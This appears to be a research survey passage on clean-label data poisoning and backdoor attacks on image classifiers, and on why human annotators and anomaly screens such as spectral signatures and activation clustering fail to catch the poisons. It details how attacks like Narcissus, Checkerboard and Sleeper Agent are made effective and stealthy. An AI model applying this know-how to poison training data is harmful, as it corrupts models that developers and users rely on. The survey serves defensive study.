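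Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran far more trials and found that success rates vary widely between targets. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes with a budget of 1%, trying all nine wrong labels for each airplane and training eight networks for each combination. Gradient matching succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded with all eight networks in 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

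Much of this variation can be predicted without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all passes through the training data. They then attacked the 50 images in each class that the networks classified most reliably and the 50 they classified least reliably, for a total of 72,000 attack runs. For airplanes, the attack succeeded on 47% of runs with reliable images and 94% with unreliable ones. Some of the unreliable images hardly needed poisoning, since the clean model already gave the wrong label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. The gap between the two groups widens when there are fewer poisons. With dogs as targets, 500 poisons almost always succeeded on both groups, but 50 poisons succeeded 26% of the time on the reliable images and 66% on the unreliable ones. The method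 did not give consistent predictions on Tiny ImageNet.

An attacker may also be able to start from better base images. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses an image generator to produce base images that match their labels but already lie close to effective poisons. It then crafts poisons from these images and keeps the ones with the lowest attack loss. The resulting attacks were stronger than those built on randomly chosen photographs.

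### Poisons that do not collide

Neither method requires a poison to resemble the target in feature space. *MetaPoison* plotted the last feature layer of a pretrained network after five poisons had successfully attacked it during retraining. The poisons did not overlap with the target or even lie among the other images of its class. Geiping and colleagues also found no overlap with the target when they plotted the features of gradient-matching poisons in a network trained on them. The poisons' distances from the center of their own class were distributed much like those of clean images.

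This matters for detection because a detector can look for collisions. An image labeled "dog" that sits among birds in feature space has neighbors with a different label, and the detector Deep k-NN removes images with that kind of mismatch. When Han and colleagues ran it on training sets with 500 gradient-matching poisons and a perturbation bound of 8, it found 19 of them on average. It did only somewhat better on attacks that do target feature space, finding 34 feature collision poisons and 65 bullseye polytope poisons.

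The poisons may still be detectable in other layers. In one successful from-scratch attack with 50 poisons, *MetaPoison* found that the poisons lay among images of the target's class in the network's early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer. A detector that checks only the last layer would miss this pattern.

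## How can a backdoor be planted without a wrong label?

A dirty-label attacker plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to images of other classes and relabeling them as the target class. A clean-label attacker can use only images that already belong to the target class, and just adding a trigger to them rarely works. The network can classify those images from their natural content, so it learns little connection between the trigger and the label. Attackers have found several ways to overcome this problem, and some of the newer ones need only a few dozen images.

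### Why training passes over the trigger

A classifier gives each class a probability. Let p be the probability it gives to the label that a training image carries. With the usual training loss, each step raises that label's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so images that the network already classifies confidently change it very little. The same factor governs the weight that connects the trigger to the label. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the network is almost fully trained:

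- A triggered bird that the network recognizes with p = 0.99 strengthens the trigger's weight by 0.01 units.
- A triggered car with the false label "bird", for which p = 0.01, strengthens it by 0.99 units, or 99 times as much.
- A triggered bird that the network finds ambiguous, with p = 0.5, strengthens it by 0.5 units, or 50 times as much.

Early in training, p is low for every image, so the network learns something about the trigger even from easy images. This effect fades as the network learns what birds look like.

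Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested the simple approach on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. When they added a small, visible corner pattern to 1,250 images of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, 75 images were enough for a very effective attack.

The false labels also made the poisons easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to rank a training set containing 100 dirty-label poisons by how poorly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the poisons were among the 300 worst-fitting images, and anyone looking through those images would see that the poisons were mislabeled.

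### Making the natural content harder to use

Turner and colleagues made each image harder to classify before adding the trigger. In one version, they altered the image as in an adversarial example, so that a separately trained network tended to misclassify it. In the other, they used an image generator to blend it slightly with an image of another class. The adversarial version worked better. With 75 poisoned images that still matched their labels, the attack succeeded more than half the time on five of the ten classes.

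The training records support this explanation. The network fitted the poisoned images well when they carried the trigger, but its error on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. When the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so heavily that it misclassified ordinary images of that class.

Adding a little random noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, but heavy noise made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that if noise leaves a poison with almost no recognizable content, the model can fit it with a weak response to the trigger, which can't override the clear content of a test image. Adversarial changes may work better because they add features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training too.

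An attacker can also look for images that are already hard to classify. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) considers a supplier who provides all the images of one class, such as photographs of their own face, and knows nothing about the other classes or the developer's network. The supplier compares the images using a public pretrained network and poisons the ones least like the rest of the class.

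The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, which is 10% of the target class and 1% of the training set. The developer trained a ResNet-18.

| Trigger | Images chosen at random | Images unlike the rest of their class |
|---|---|---|
| Small visible patch | 45% | 92% |
| Second picture blended in | 38% | 61% |
| Wave pattern | 61% | 85% |

With 250 poisoned images, choosing which images to poison raised the patch's success rate from 31% to 90%. The gains were much smaller on traffic-sign photographs, from 6% to at most 11% with a tenth of the target class poisoned. The 45% success rate with randomly chosen images is also far higher than Turner and colleagues got with more poisoned images, so how poorly the simple approach works depends a lot on the pattern and the training setup.

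### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

In the attacks described so far, the trigger appears in the poisoned images, so a reviewer might notice the same odd pattern in several of them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that avoids this by adapting feature collision. Each poison looks like an ordinary image of the target class but has almost the same features as an image of another class with the trigger added. The attacker keeps the triggered images private and first uses the trigger on the finished model.

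If the developer trains only the last layer, such a poison has nearly the same effect as a dirty-label one, because the last layer receives only features. Saha and colleagues trained the last layer of AlexNet on pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target class with a perturbation bound of 16. Accuracy on triggered images of the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98%. With 100 dirty-label poisons instead, accuracy on triggered images fell only slightly further, to 42.4%.

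That near-equality depends on the attacker knowing the feature layers and the developer leaving them fixed. In a version that matched features at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50% when the developer trained only the last layer and 65% when they trained the last three. The attack was also harder on larger tasks. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisons sent 36% of triggered images to the target class, and 1,000 poisons sent 63%. The attack almost always fails against networks trained from scratch.

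In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used gradient matching to make hidden triggers work on models trained from scratch. The attacker matches the average gradient over many triggered images of one source class, rather than the gradient for a single target image, so that the backdoor also works on new images.

Gradient matching alone gave a success rate of 34% on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16. The attacker can also poison the images with the largest training gradients, which are generally hard for the network to classify, and retrain the substitute network on the poisons several times while crafting them. Either step alone raised the success rate to about 60%, and both together raised it to 85%.

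The success rate depended heavily on the budget and the bound:

| Poisons | Share of CIFAR-10 | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 16 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 16 | 50% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 16 | 72% |
| 500 | 1% | 16 | 85% |
| 500 | 1% | 8 | 37% |

These figures apply when the attacker knows the developer's architecture. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on other architectures, but crafting them on several networks raised the rate to 54% on a network outside that group. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned. Results also varied widely between pairs of classes, partly because a large object can dominate the image even when the trigger is present.

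### Choosing a pattern that networks learn easily

Hidden-trigger attacks and Sleeper Agent both start with an arbitrary trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead optimizes the trigger. It searches for a faint pattern that makes a substitute network more confident that images of the target class belong to that class. This pattern acts like a concentrated version of the class's own features, so a network trained on the poisoned images readily associates it with the label.

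The pattern moves images toward the inside of the target class in feature space. This direction depends mostly on the target class and much less on its boundaries with other classes, so the attacker can train the substitute model without images from those classes, using only images from the target class and a public collection of roughly similar pictures.

With Narcissus, 25 poisons among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 made the model assign 97% of triggered images to the target class. The success rate was nearly 100% with three poisons among 12,454 photographs of famous faces, and 86% with 50 among the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet. The trigger was kept within a bound of 16 in training, but Zeng and colleagues made it three times as strong at test time. They argue that people check test inputs less carefully than training data.

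*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) designs the trigger without a substitute network or any data. It is based on the idea that a network will easily learn a pattern that stands out from the natural variation between images. Suppose average brightness typically varies by 60 units from one photograph to the next, while the contrast between neighboring pixels varies by only 5. A 10-unit shift in brightness would be lost in the ordinary variation, but the same shift in contrast would be twice the usual spread.

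Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is very unusual. Under a simple mathematical model of this similarity, Yang and colleagues proved that a fine checkerboard contrasts most with natural images. The proof covers only this contrast, and they tested by experiment whether networks learn the checkerboard best.

On CIFAR-10, 20 poisons with a bound of 10 had a 95.72% success rate, with the trigger no stronger at test time than in training. A single poison had a 74% success rate. A clean network put only 5% of triggered images in the target class, so the backdoor came from the poisons. Under the same conditions, random black-and-white speckle reached 4% and a coarser checkerboard 34%. A pattern calculated from the statistics of all 50,000 training images reached 93%, so access to the data did not help the attacker.

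The attack was less efficient on larger images and on some newer networks. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues needed 520 poisons and a bound of 16 to reach 84% success. They describe the 520 poisons as 0.4% of the training set, but that is 40% of the target class. Against two transformers (a newer type of network) trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 36% and 50% of the time with 20 poisons.

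Ordinary image processing can also remove such a fine pattern. On CIFAR-10, strong blurring or JPEG compression at quality 85 or lower cut the success rate below 1%. A coarser pattern with 100 poisons brought the rate back up to 48% at quality 85, so an attacker who expects compression can partly adapt but needs more poisons.

### Poisoning generated training images

Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to produce more, a practice called generative data augmentation. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, consider an attacker who poisons some of these images. The attacker must control either the generation process or the images it supplies.

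Existing pixel-level triggers worked much less well on generated images than on photographs. Xiang and colleagues trace this to the quantity p described above, measured here as a clean network's average confidence in the correct class after the attacker adds the trigger. On a small ImageNet set, p was 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for generated images. A network could therefore recognize the generated images more easily from their content, so training on them would teach it to rely less on the trigger. On a set of pet pictures, however, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a gap too small to explain much.

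Their solution, InvLBA, adds the trigger to the generator's internal representation of a picture while it is still forming. The remaining generation steps then blend the trigger into the image. This lowered the average confidence to 0.38 on the ImageNet set and 0.23 on the pets, and Xiang and colleagues report that the success rate improved by an average of 46.43% across their datasets. They also argue that generated images are a good place to hide a trigger because they already contain odd details.

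### How clean-label and dirty-label backdoors compare

Researchers generally consider clean-label backdoors weaker but stealthier. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes them this way in a study of models that process both images and text, and *Mirage* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as harder to carry out on systems that detect objects from laser scans.

Zeng and colleagues tested the same triggers with true and false labels on CIFAR-10. With 25 poisoned images, a visible patch succeeded 88% of the time with false labels and 3% with true ones, while a blended picture succeeded 78% and 1% of the time. To make simple clean-label poisoning effective, they had to poison about 70% of the target class.

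With only 50 poisoned examples on Tiny ImageNet, however, both dirty-label attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while Narcissus reached 86%. A well-chosen pattern can therefore matter more than control over the labels when an attacker can poison very few examples.

Comparing the clean-label attacks with each other is harder because their results vary so much between laboratories. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 in three tests.

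| Attack | 25 poisons, Zeng and colleagues | 20 poisons, Yang and colleagues | 500 poisons, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 3% | 1% | 23% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6% | 1% | 61% |
| Narcissus | 97% | 1% | 50% |
| Checkerboard | Not tested | 96% | 100% |

The 20-poison test used a bound of 10 and kept the trigger at its training strength. The 500-poison test used the settings published for each older attack and a bound of 16 for Checkerboard. Sleeper Agent's figures cover only triggered images from its source class.

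Narcissus's success rate fell from 97% to 1% in the 20-poison test, where both the bound and the test-time trigger were weaker. It is less clear why Narcissus did so much worse with 500 poisons than with 25 in the original study. Each team's attack did best in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that Checkerboard's main advantage is that it needs few poisons, since four older attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time with 500.

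With either kind of backdoor, the attacker has to add the trigger at test time, and a clean-label attacker often uses a stronger version than the one in the training images. Turner and colleagues hid a faint version of their pattern in 300 or more training images, then used the fully visible version on the trained model. In experiments where the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost every time.

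How much access an attacker needs depends on the kind of trigger. An attacker can put a patch on a real object as a sticker, but a faint pattern covering the whole image normally requires access to the digital file. Zeng and colleagues did get a version of Narcissus to work on physical objects by designing the pattern to tolerate changes in how a camera captures it. They could not fine-tune or amplify the pixel values in that setting because the camera determines what reaches the model.

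An attacker who controls some labels can also combine clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adds correctly labeled poisons to a dirty-label attack to reduce its unintended effects. Even a modest number of these poisons made the backdoor much harder to detect than it was with the dirty-label attack alone.

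## Can human reviewers pick out the poisons?

Human reviewers usually cannot pick out clean-label poisons. In the main test, professional annotators missed more than 86% of them, though they caught about nine in ten poisons with wrong labels. Such mistakes also matter for automated defenses, because many of them need a set of clean examples, which people usually assemble.

### The 48-annotator study

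Zeng and colleagues ran this test for *META-SIFT*. They built 16 training sets from CIFAR-10, one for each of 16 attacks, with 100 poisons among the 1,000 images in each set. They hired 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies and assigned three to each set. Each annotator inspected only one set, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. A web page showed each image with its label, and the annotator had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with that label.

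| What the attacker altered | Attacks tested | Poisons missed | Poisoned share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only (clean-label) | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

The annotators did little better than chance on clean-label attacks, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisons. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The last column combines the two kinds of error, assuming this false-alarm rate was the same for every kind of attack. On that assumption, an annotator reviewing a clean-label set would discard about 96 of the 1,000 images and reduce the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%.

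This is probably because the annotators could tell by looking whether an image matched its label, but that was only half of the question, and clean-label poisons pass that check. The false alarms fit this explanation. For *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, annotators sorted 500 ordinary CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes and agreed with the official label 93% of the time. People checking labels would therefore dispute about 7% of ordinary images, not far from the 9.13% false-alarm rate in the larger study. The annotators agreed with the labels of 500 generated base images 96.8% of the time, so a label check would pass more of these than of the real photographs.

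Annotators can even supply the label that the attacker needs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studies image generators that learn from people's choices between two pictures. The attacker faintly alters the picture that people are likely to prefer, then lets them choose. In a blind study of 120 pairs, each judged by three annotators, the annotators preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only 0.83% of the altered pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* acknowledges that the study was small.

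The 48-annotator study has several limits. It used CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say that resolution and subject matter could affect the results. Only 15 annotators saw the five clean-label attacks, which were all backdoors: Turner and colleagues' attack, the hidden-trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus. No triggerless attack was tested. Reviewers might do better against feature collision with a strong overlay, which leaves visible traces of the target in some pictures. Poisons also made up a tenth of each set, whereas most attacks alter 1% of the training data or less.

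### Larger pictures and briefed reviewers

The study also does not establish whether the annotators could not see the alterations or were just not looking for them. Other experiments help separate these explanations because participants are told what the attack does and asked to find the altered image.

Xiang and colleagues briefed 20 participants on typical triggers and showed them groups of five images, with one poison in each group from the researchers' attack on generated training images. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets. Participants chose the wrong image 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.43% on a ten-class part of ImageNet and 79.45% on photographs of cars. Guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. The briefing didn't help in this test, and neither did the higher resolution of the ImageNet and car pictures.

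*Megatron* (2024), which describes a clean-label backdoor for vision transformers, briefed 50 volunteers on the attack and showed them each poison next to its benign counterpart, help that reviewers would not normally have. The volunteers then chose which of the two was malicious. For about half of the 80 poisons, they were right less than 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result is less informative about the other half, some of which they may have recognized quite reliably. In both experiments, the people who designed the attack also ran the test, and they had an interest in showing that their triggers were invisible.

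Briefed reviewers did better against *WaNet* (2021), a backdoor attack that slightly warps the image and normally changes the label too. Forty people, trained to recognize the attack, looked at 25 traffic-sign images mixed with 25 altered copies. They accepted 38.6% of the altered images as genuine. They were wrong on 28% of the images overall, which implies they rejected about 17% of the genuine ones. With the older triggers in the comparison, at most about 7% of answers were wrong. People can therefore learn to spot some triggers, especially visible ones.

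These error rates would be a problem in a real dataset, where poisons are much rarer. Suppose reviewers with the same skill inspected 10,000 images, of which 100 were altered. They would catch about 61 of the 100 altered images but also reject about 1,700 genuine ones, or 28 for every poison they found.

Evidence on expert reviewers comes from medicine, though it concerns fake test images rather than poisoned training data. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used an image generator to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. Five breast-imaging radiologists then examined a mix of real and altered images at 1,728 × 1,408 pixels. They recognized 29% to 71% of the fakes, and their years of experience did not predict how well they did.

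The radiologists then studied 100 examples that showed the real image, the fake and the difference between them side by side. On a new set of images, two recognized more fakes than before, two did about as well and one did worse. One of the two who improved also mistook more real images for fakes, correctly identifying 49% of the real ones, down from 65%. Counting real and fake images together, only one of the five became more accurate.

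Higher resolution did not help the radiologists either. Before the training, the two who also examined smaller versions (1,024 × 832 pixels) were more accurate overall on those than on the larger images (77% against 61%, and 61% against 58%). The fakes in this study changed medically important content, which radiologists know how to examine, but a clean-label poison doesn't need to change anything that matters to a person.

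### What a missed poison does to a defense

Many automated defenses use a reference set of clean examples to identify what is suspicious or repair a trained model. According to Han and colleagues, several well-known methods require 100 or 1,000 verified images, and one requires 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. *SCR*, a detector from November 2026, still requires a small labeled reference set.

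Developers can avoid the problem if they have a trustworthy source of reference images. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), which uses 250 to 2,000 reference images for CIFAR-10, suggests that defenders take and label their own photographs. This works for common subjects such as frogs and trucks, but it is harder for a model with thousands of classes or one trained on data scraped from the web. Developers of such models may have to choose their references from the collection the attacker has poisoned.

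Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a training set with clean-label poisons, and the developer picks 1,000 images at random as candidates for the reference set. About ten of them will be poisons. If reviewers miss 86% of these, eight or nine will remain. With only 100 candidates, the chance that at least one poison gets past the reviewers is still about 58%.

Zeng and colleagues measured what such mistakes do to five defenses. They ran each one with a clean reference set and then with a contaminated one:

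| Defense and what the score measures | Bad examples in the reference set | Score with clean set | Score with contaminated set | Score for guessing or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisons caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair (lower is better) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
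| I-BAU: attack success after repair (lower is better) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on partly mislabeled data | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The frequency detector looks for unusual patterns in how pixel values vary across an image. With a single poison among its references, it caught 3.11% of the poisons, though the exact figure may depend on the setup. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's 100 references at random from data with 5% poisons, and it caught 45% of the poisons from the same kind of attack. Deleting half the training set at random would catch more poisons than the detector did in either test.

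I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both try to remove a model's backdoor. They estimate the trigger, add it to some of the reference images and retrain the model to give those images their correct labels. A poison in the reference set has the opposite effect because it pairs the real trigger with the attacker's label. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to these poisons because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisons can outweigh those images.

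Han and colleagues summarize these results as all five defenses collapsing when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. But the tests of Neural Cleanse and MW-Net used 3% and 20% contamination, and MW-Net still did much better than training without a defense.

A newer defense can be even more sensitive to poisons in its reference set. *GARD* (2026) describes a way to repair models that match pictures with text, using 20,000 reference images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. With clean references, the repair cut the attack's success rate to 0.82%. One poison in the reference set raised the rate to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 60–61%, so the developer could not have noticed the problem from accuracy alone.

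All these contamination tests used wrongly labeled examples, which reviewers usually catch. But in the 48-annotator study, review would still have left about 1.3% of the images poisoned when the attacker altered both image and label, more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU.

Far more clean-label poisons would get past reviewers, but the tests do not show how much damage each one would do in a reference set. A Narcissus poison could plausibly do similar damage to I-BAU, since it also pairs the trigger with the attacker's label. Hidden-trigger and gradient-matching poisons contain no trigger to reinforce, so their effect is harder to predict. Zeng and colleagues' solution is to use an algorithm, Meta-Sift, instead of people to choose the reference images.

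## Why do standard anomaly screens miss them?

An anomaly screen scores how unusual each training example is and removes the highest scorers before training. Clean-label poisons often get through because their alterations are small compared with the natural differences between photographs. Many screens also measure images with a network that has already trained on the poisons, and that training can make the poisons look ordinary. Screens do work against some attacks, mainly those that use wrong labels.

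### What each screen measures

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the first five screens in the table. Two others were designed to find backdoors. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed spectral signatures, and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed activation clustering. Here x is an image's pixels or features, y is its label, and μ_y is the mean of all examples with that label.

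| Screen | Score | What it assumes about a poison |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class mean | ‖x − μ_y‖ | It is far from the typical member of its class |
| Slab | Size of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_y) | It is displaced along the line joining two class means |
| Training loss | L(θ; x, y) | The model has trouble fitting its label |
| Singular-value residual | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | It lies outside the main directions of the data |
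| Nearest-neighbor distance | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbor | It is isolated |
| Spectral signature | ((x − μ_y) · v)² | It shares a strong feature with the other poisons |
| Activation clustering | Which of two clusters x falls into | It belongs to a small, separate group within its class |

The weights θ come from a model trained on the whole suspect dataset. V holds the few directions that account for most of the data, so the singular-value residual is high for images outside those directions. The direction v is the one in which the features of one class vary most, so the spectral signature is high for images far along it.

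In the earlier two-feature example, two screens can rank the same points differently. The dogs were centered at (−2, 0), the fish at (2, 0), and the poison labeled "dog" lay at (1, 2.9). The poison is 4.2 units from the dogs' center, 3 units toward the fish and 2.9 sideways. Suppose the training set also contains an odd but genuine dog at (−2, 4.5), which is 4.5 units from the center. A screen based on distance would remove this dog before the poison. The slab score measures only distance along the line between the two centers, so it is zero for the odd dog and high for the poison. But the slab would miss a poison displaced only sideways.

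### Why pixel distances reveal so little

Suppose each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differs from the class average by 0.25. The picture is then about √3072 × 0.25, or 13.9, away from the class average.

If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the whole change has a length of about 1.74. Unless the change happens to point away from the class mean, the two distances combine like the sides of a right triangle:

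√(13.86² + 1.74²) ≈ 13.97

The poisoned image is less than 1% farther from the class mean than the original. An unusual background or stronger contrast could easily increase that distance more. The attacker aligns the change with the network's features and has no reason to point it directly away from the class mean.

Screening raw pixels works poorly even when the trigger is visible and the labels are wrong. Tran and colleagues found that the signal in the pixels was too weak for their method to detect. Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, and separated poisoned from clean images with only 58.6% accuracy. Clustering the network's features instead raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

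### When a backdoor leaves a signature

To compute spectral signatures, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's features in a late layer. Within each class, they find the direction in which the features vary most and score each image by its squared distance from the class mean along that direction. They then remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

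This works if the poisons themselves create the direction of greatest variation. Let p be the poisoned share of a class and D the distance between the average poison and the average clean image. The clean images then lie, on average, pD on one side of the combined mean, and the poisons lie (1 − p)D on the other. The extra variance in that direction is

(1 − p)(pD)² + p((1 − p)D)² = p(1 − p)D²

Suppose, for illustration, that the clean images have a variance of 4 in their most variable direction and 1 in the direction of the poisons. Suppose also that the poisons vary among themselves as much as clean images do.

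| Poisoned share of the class | D | Added variance | Total variance in the poisons' direction | Is it the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.81 | 1.81 | No |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.4% (20 of 5,000 images) | 10 | 0.4 | 1.4 | No |

The poisons in the last row lie ten times as far out as the ordinary spread in their direction, but they are too few for the screen to measure that direction.

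Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates nearly all the poisons from the clean images if D² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ² = 4, D must be at least 15.5 if poisons make up 10% of the images, and at least 77 if there are 20 poisons in 5,000 images. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the smallest possible constant.

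The screen did well on the attacks it was designed for. Tran and colleagues added 500 wrongly labeled images with a trigger to one CIFAR-10 class. In their main experiments, the screen missed at most seven of them, and the backdoor almost disappeared after retraining. With 250 poisoned images, it usually missed only a few, but it missed 57 in the worst run, where the backdoor had worked only 74% of the time. The signature is presumably weaker when the network learns the trigger less well.

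Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signature to the changed label, which makes the network rely on the trigger. The network relies less on the trigger when the labels are correct.

Saha and colleagues tested the screen on their hidden-trigger attack, with 100 poisons among 900 images of the target class. They told the defender which class was poisoned and let the screen remove 135 images. In eight of the ten pairs of classes tested, it caught no poisons. It caught 8 in another pair and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 each time, so the screen did worse than chance in nine of the ten tests. Saha and colleagues think this is because the poisons' features were not well separated from those of clean images.

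Developers of defenses still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them where several participants train a model on their own data. *SCRUB-FL* explains the method by assuming that a trigger gives the poisons a consistent shared feature, which triggerless attacks do not need.

### Clusters without a source class

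Activation clustering also starts by training a model on the suspect data. Chen and colleagues took the features from the model's last hidden layer, reduced them to ten numbers per image and split each class into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

One test compared the sizes of the two groups in each class. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and 70/30 at worst, while poisoned classes usually split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Another test measured how well two groups fit the data. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious group and see how it classified those images. If it mostly gave them some other label, the group was probably poisoned.

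The method found nearly all the poisons among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. These poisons all had wrong labels and made up roughly a tenth or more of the affected class. Chen and colleagues expected the method to work because mislabeled poisons resemble the class they came from. For example, the network has already learned to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs, so a stop sign labeled as a speed limit still has some stop-sign features.

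A clean-label backdoor has no such source class. The new model may still classify a poisoned image of a bird labeled "bird" as a bird, in which case the image would pass the test. A triggerless attack may use only a few poisons, or even one, which is too few to form much of a cluster. The method can also work poorly when the labels are wrong. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it does not separate poisons well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture.

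### Learning features from the poisons

Training on the suspect data can help the defender find mislabeled poisons by amplifying the trigger. But it can hide correctly labeled poisons by moving them back among the clean images of their class in feature space before the defender measures anything.

In Shafahi and colleagues' retraining experiment, a screen using the clean network's features could have detected that the single poisoned frog image was far from the other frogs. Retraining moved it back among them, so a screen using the retrained network's features could not have detected it this way. They point out that crafting the poison and training the network have opposite goals.

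That attack failed, but the poisons in the successful 50-poison attack also ended up among the frogs, so a screen that used retrained features would have the same trouble with them. Gradient-matching poisons do not stand out by their distance from the class center either.

Training can lower a poison's loss enough that a loss screen misses it, even if the poison's features stay fixed. In Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish attacks, the training loss fell below 0.00001, and the model classified all the training images correctly, including the poison.

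### Screening with clean features

A defender can avoid this problem by computing features with a network that has never trained on the poisons. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained a small AlexNet on clean CIFAR-10 data and used its features to screen 16 batches of 50 feature collision poisons, all from attacks that succeeded without a defense.

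Screening images by their distance to the class mean caught 395 of the 800 poisons while discarding 1% of the clean images. A one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the bulk of each class, caught 168 at the same 1% loss of clean images. Removing images at random caught only 84, even though it discarded 10% of the clean images. Although the distance screen caught about half the poisons, the attack still succeeded in half the trials. The researchers' own detector, built to catch these poisons, did much better. The distance screen caught nearly all the convex polytope poisons, but it also discarded 9.1% of the clean images in that test.

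Aghakhani and colleagues found that the same screen can rank poisons almost perfectly and still discard many clean images. They tested it against the bullseye polytope attack with about 500 training images in ten classes, when the developer trained only the last layer. With five poisons and no defense, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time. Removing the five images farthest from the mean in each class cut this to 0.25%, but at least 45 of the 50 images removed were clean.

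On average, 4.96 of the five images removed from the poisoned class were poisons. But the defender did not know which class was poisoned and had to remove five images from every class, so about 45 of the 50 discarded images were clean. With ten poisons, removing 50 images only lowered the attack's success rate from 57.75% to 37.5%. Lowering it to 0.25% required removing 100 images, or 20% of the data.

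With 25 poisons, using the screen to discard 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that the remaining poisons have more influence as the defender removes more clean images. They also warn that in a small class, an attacker can add enough poisons to shift the class mean toward the poisons.

The larger difficulty is finding a network that has not trained on the poisons. A public pretrained network may be good enough if the new pictures resemble its training data. Otherwise the defender needs clean data to train one, and may have no way to tell which data are clean.

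### Why accurate screens still discard so many clean images

Like human reviewers, automated screens can produce far more false alarms than detections when poisons are rare. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set are poisons, and a screen catches 95% of the poisons while flagging 5% of the clean images. It would flag 475 poisons and 2,475 clean images. The 95% and 5% rates are illustrative, but they are much better than most of the results above.

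- The screen flags 475 of the 500 poisons.
- It also flags 2,475 of the 49,500 clean images.
- Only 16% of the 2,950 flagged images are poisons.

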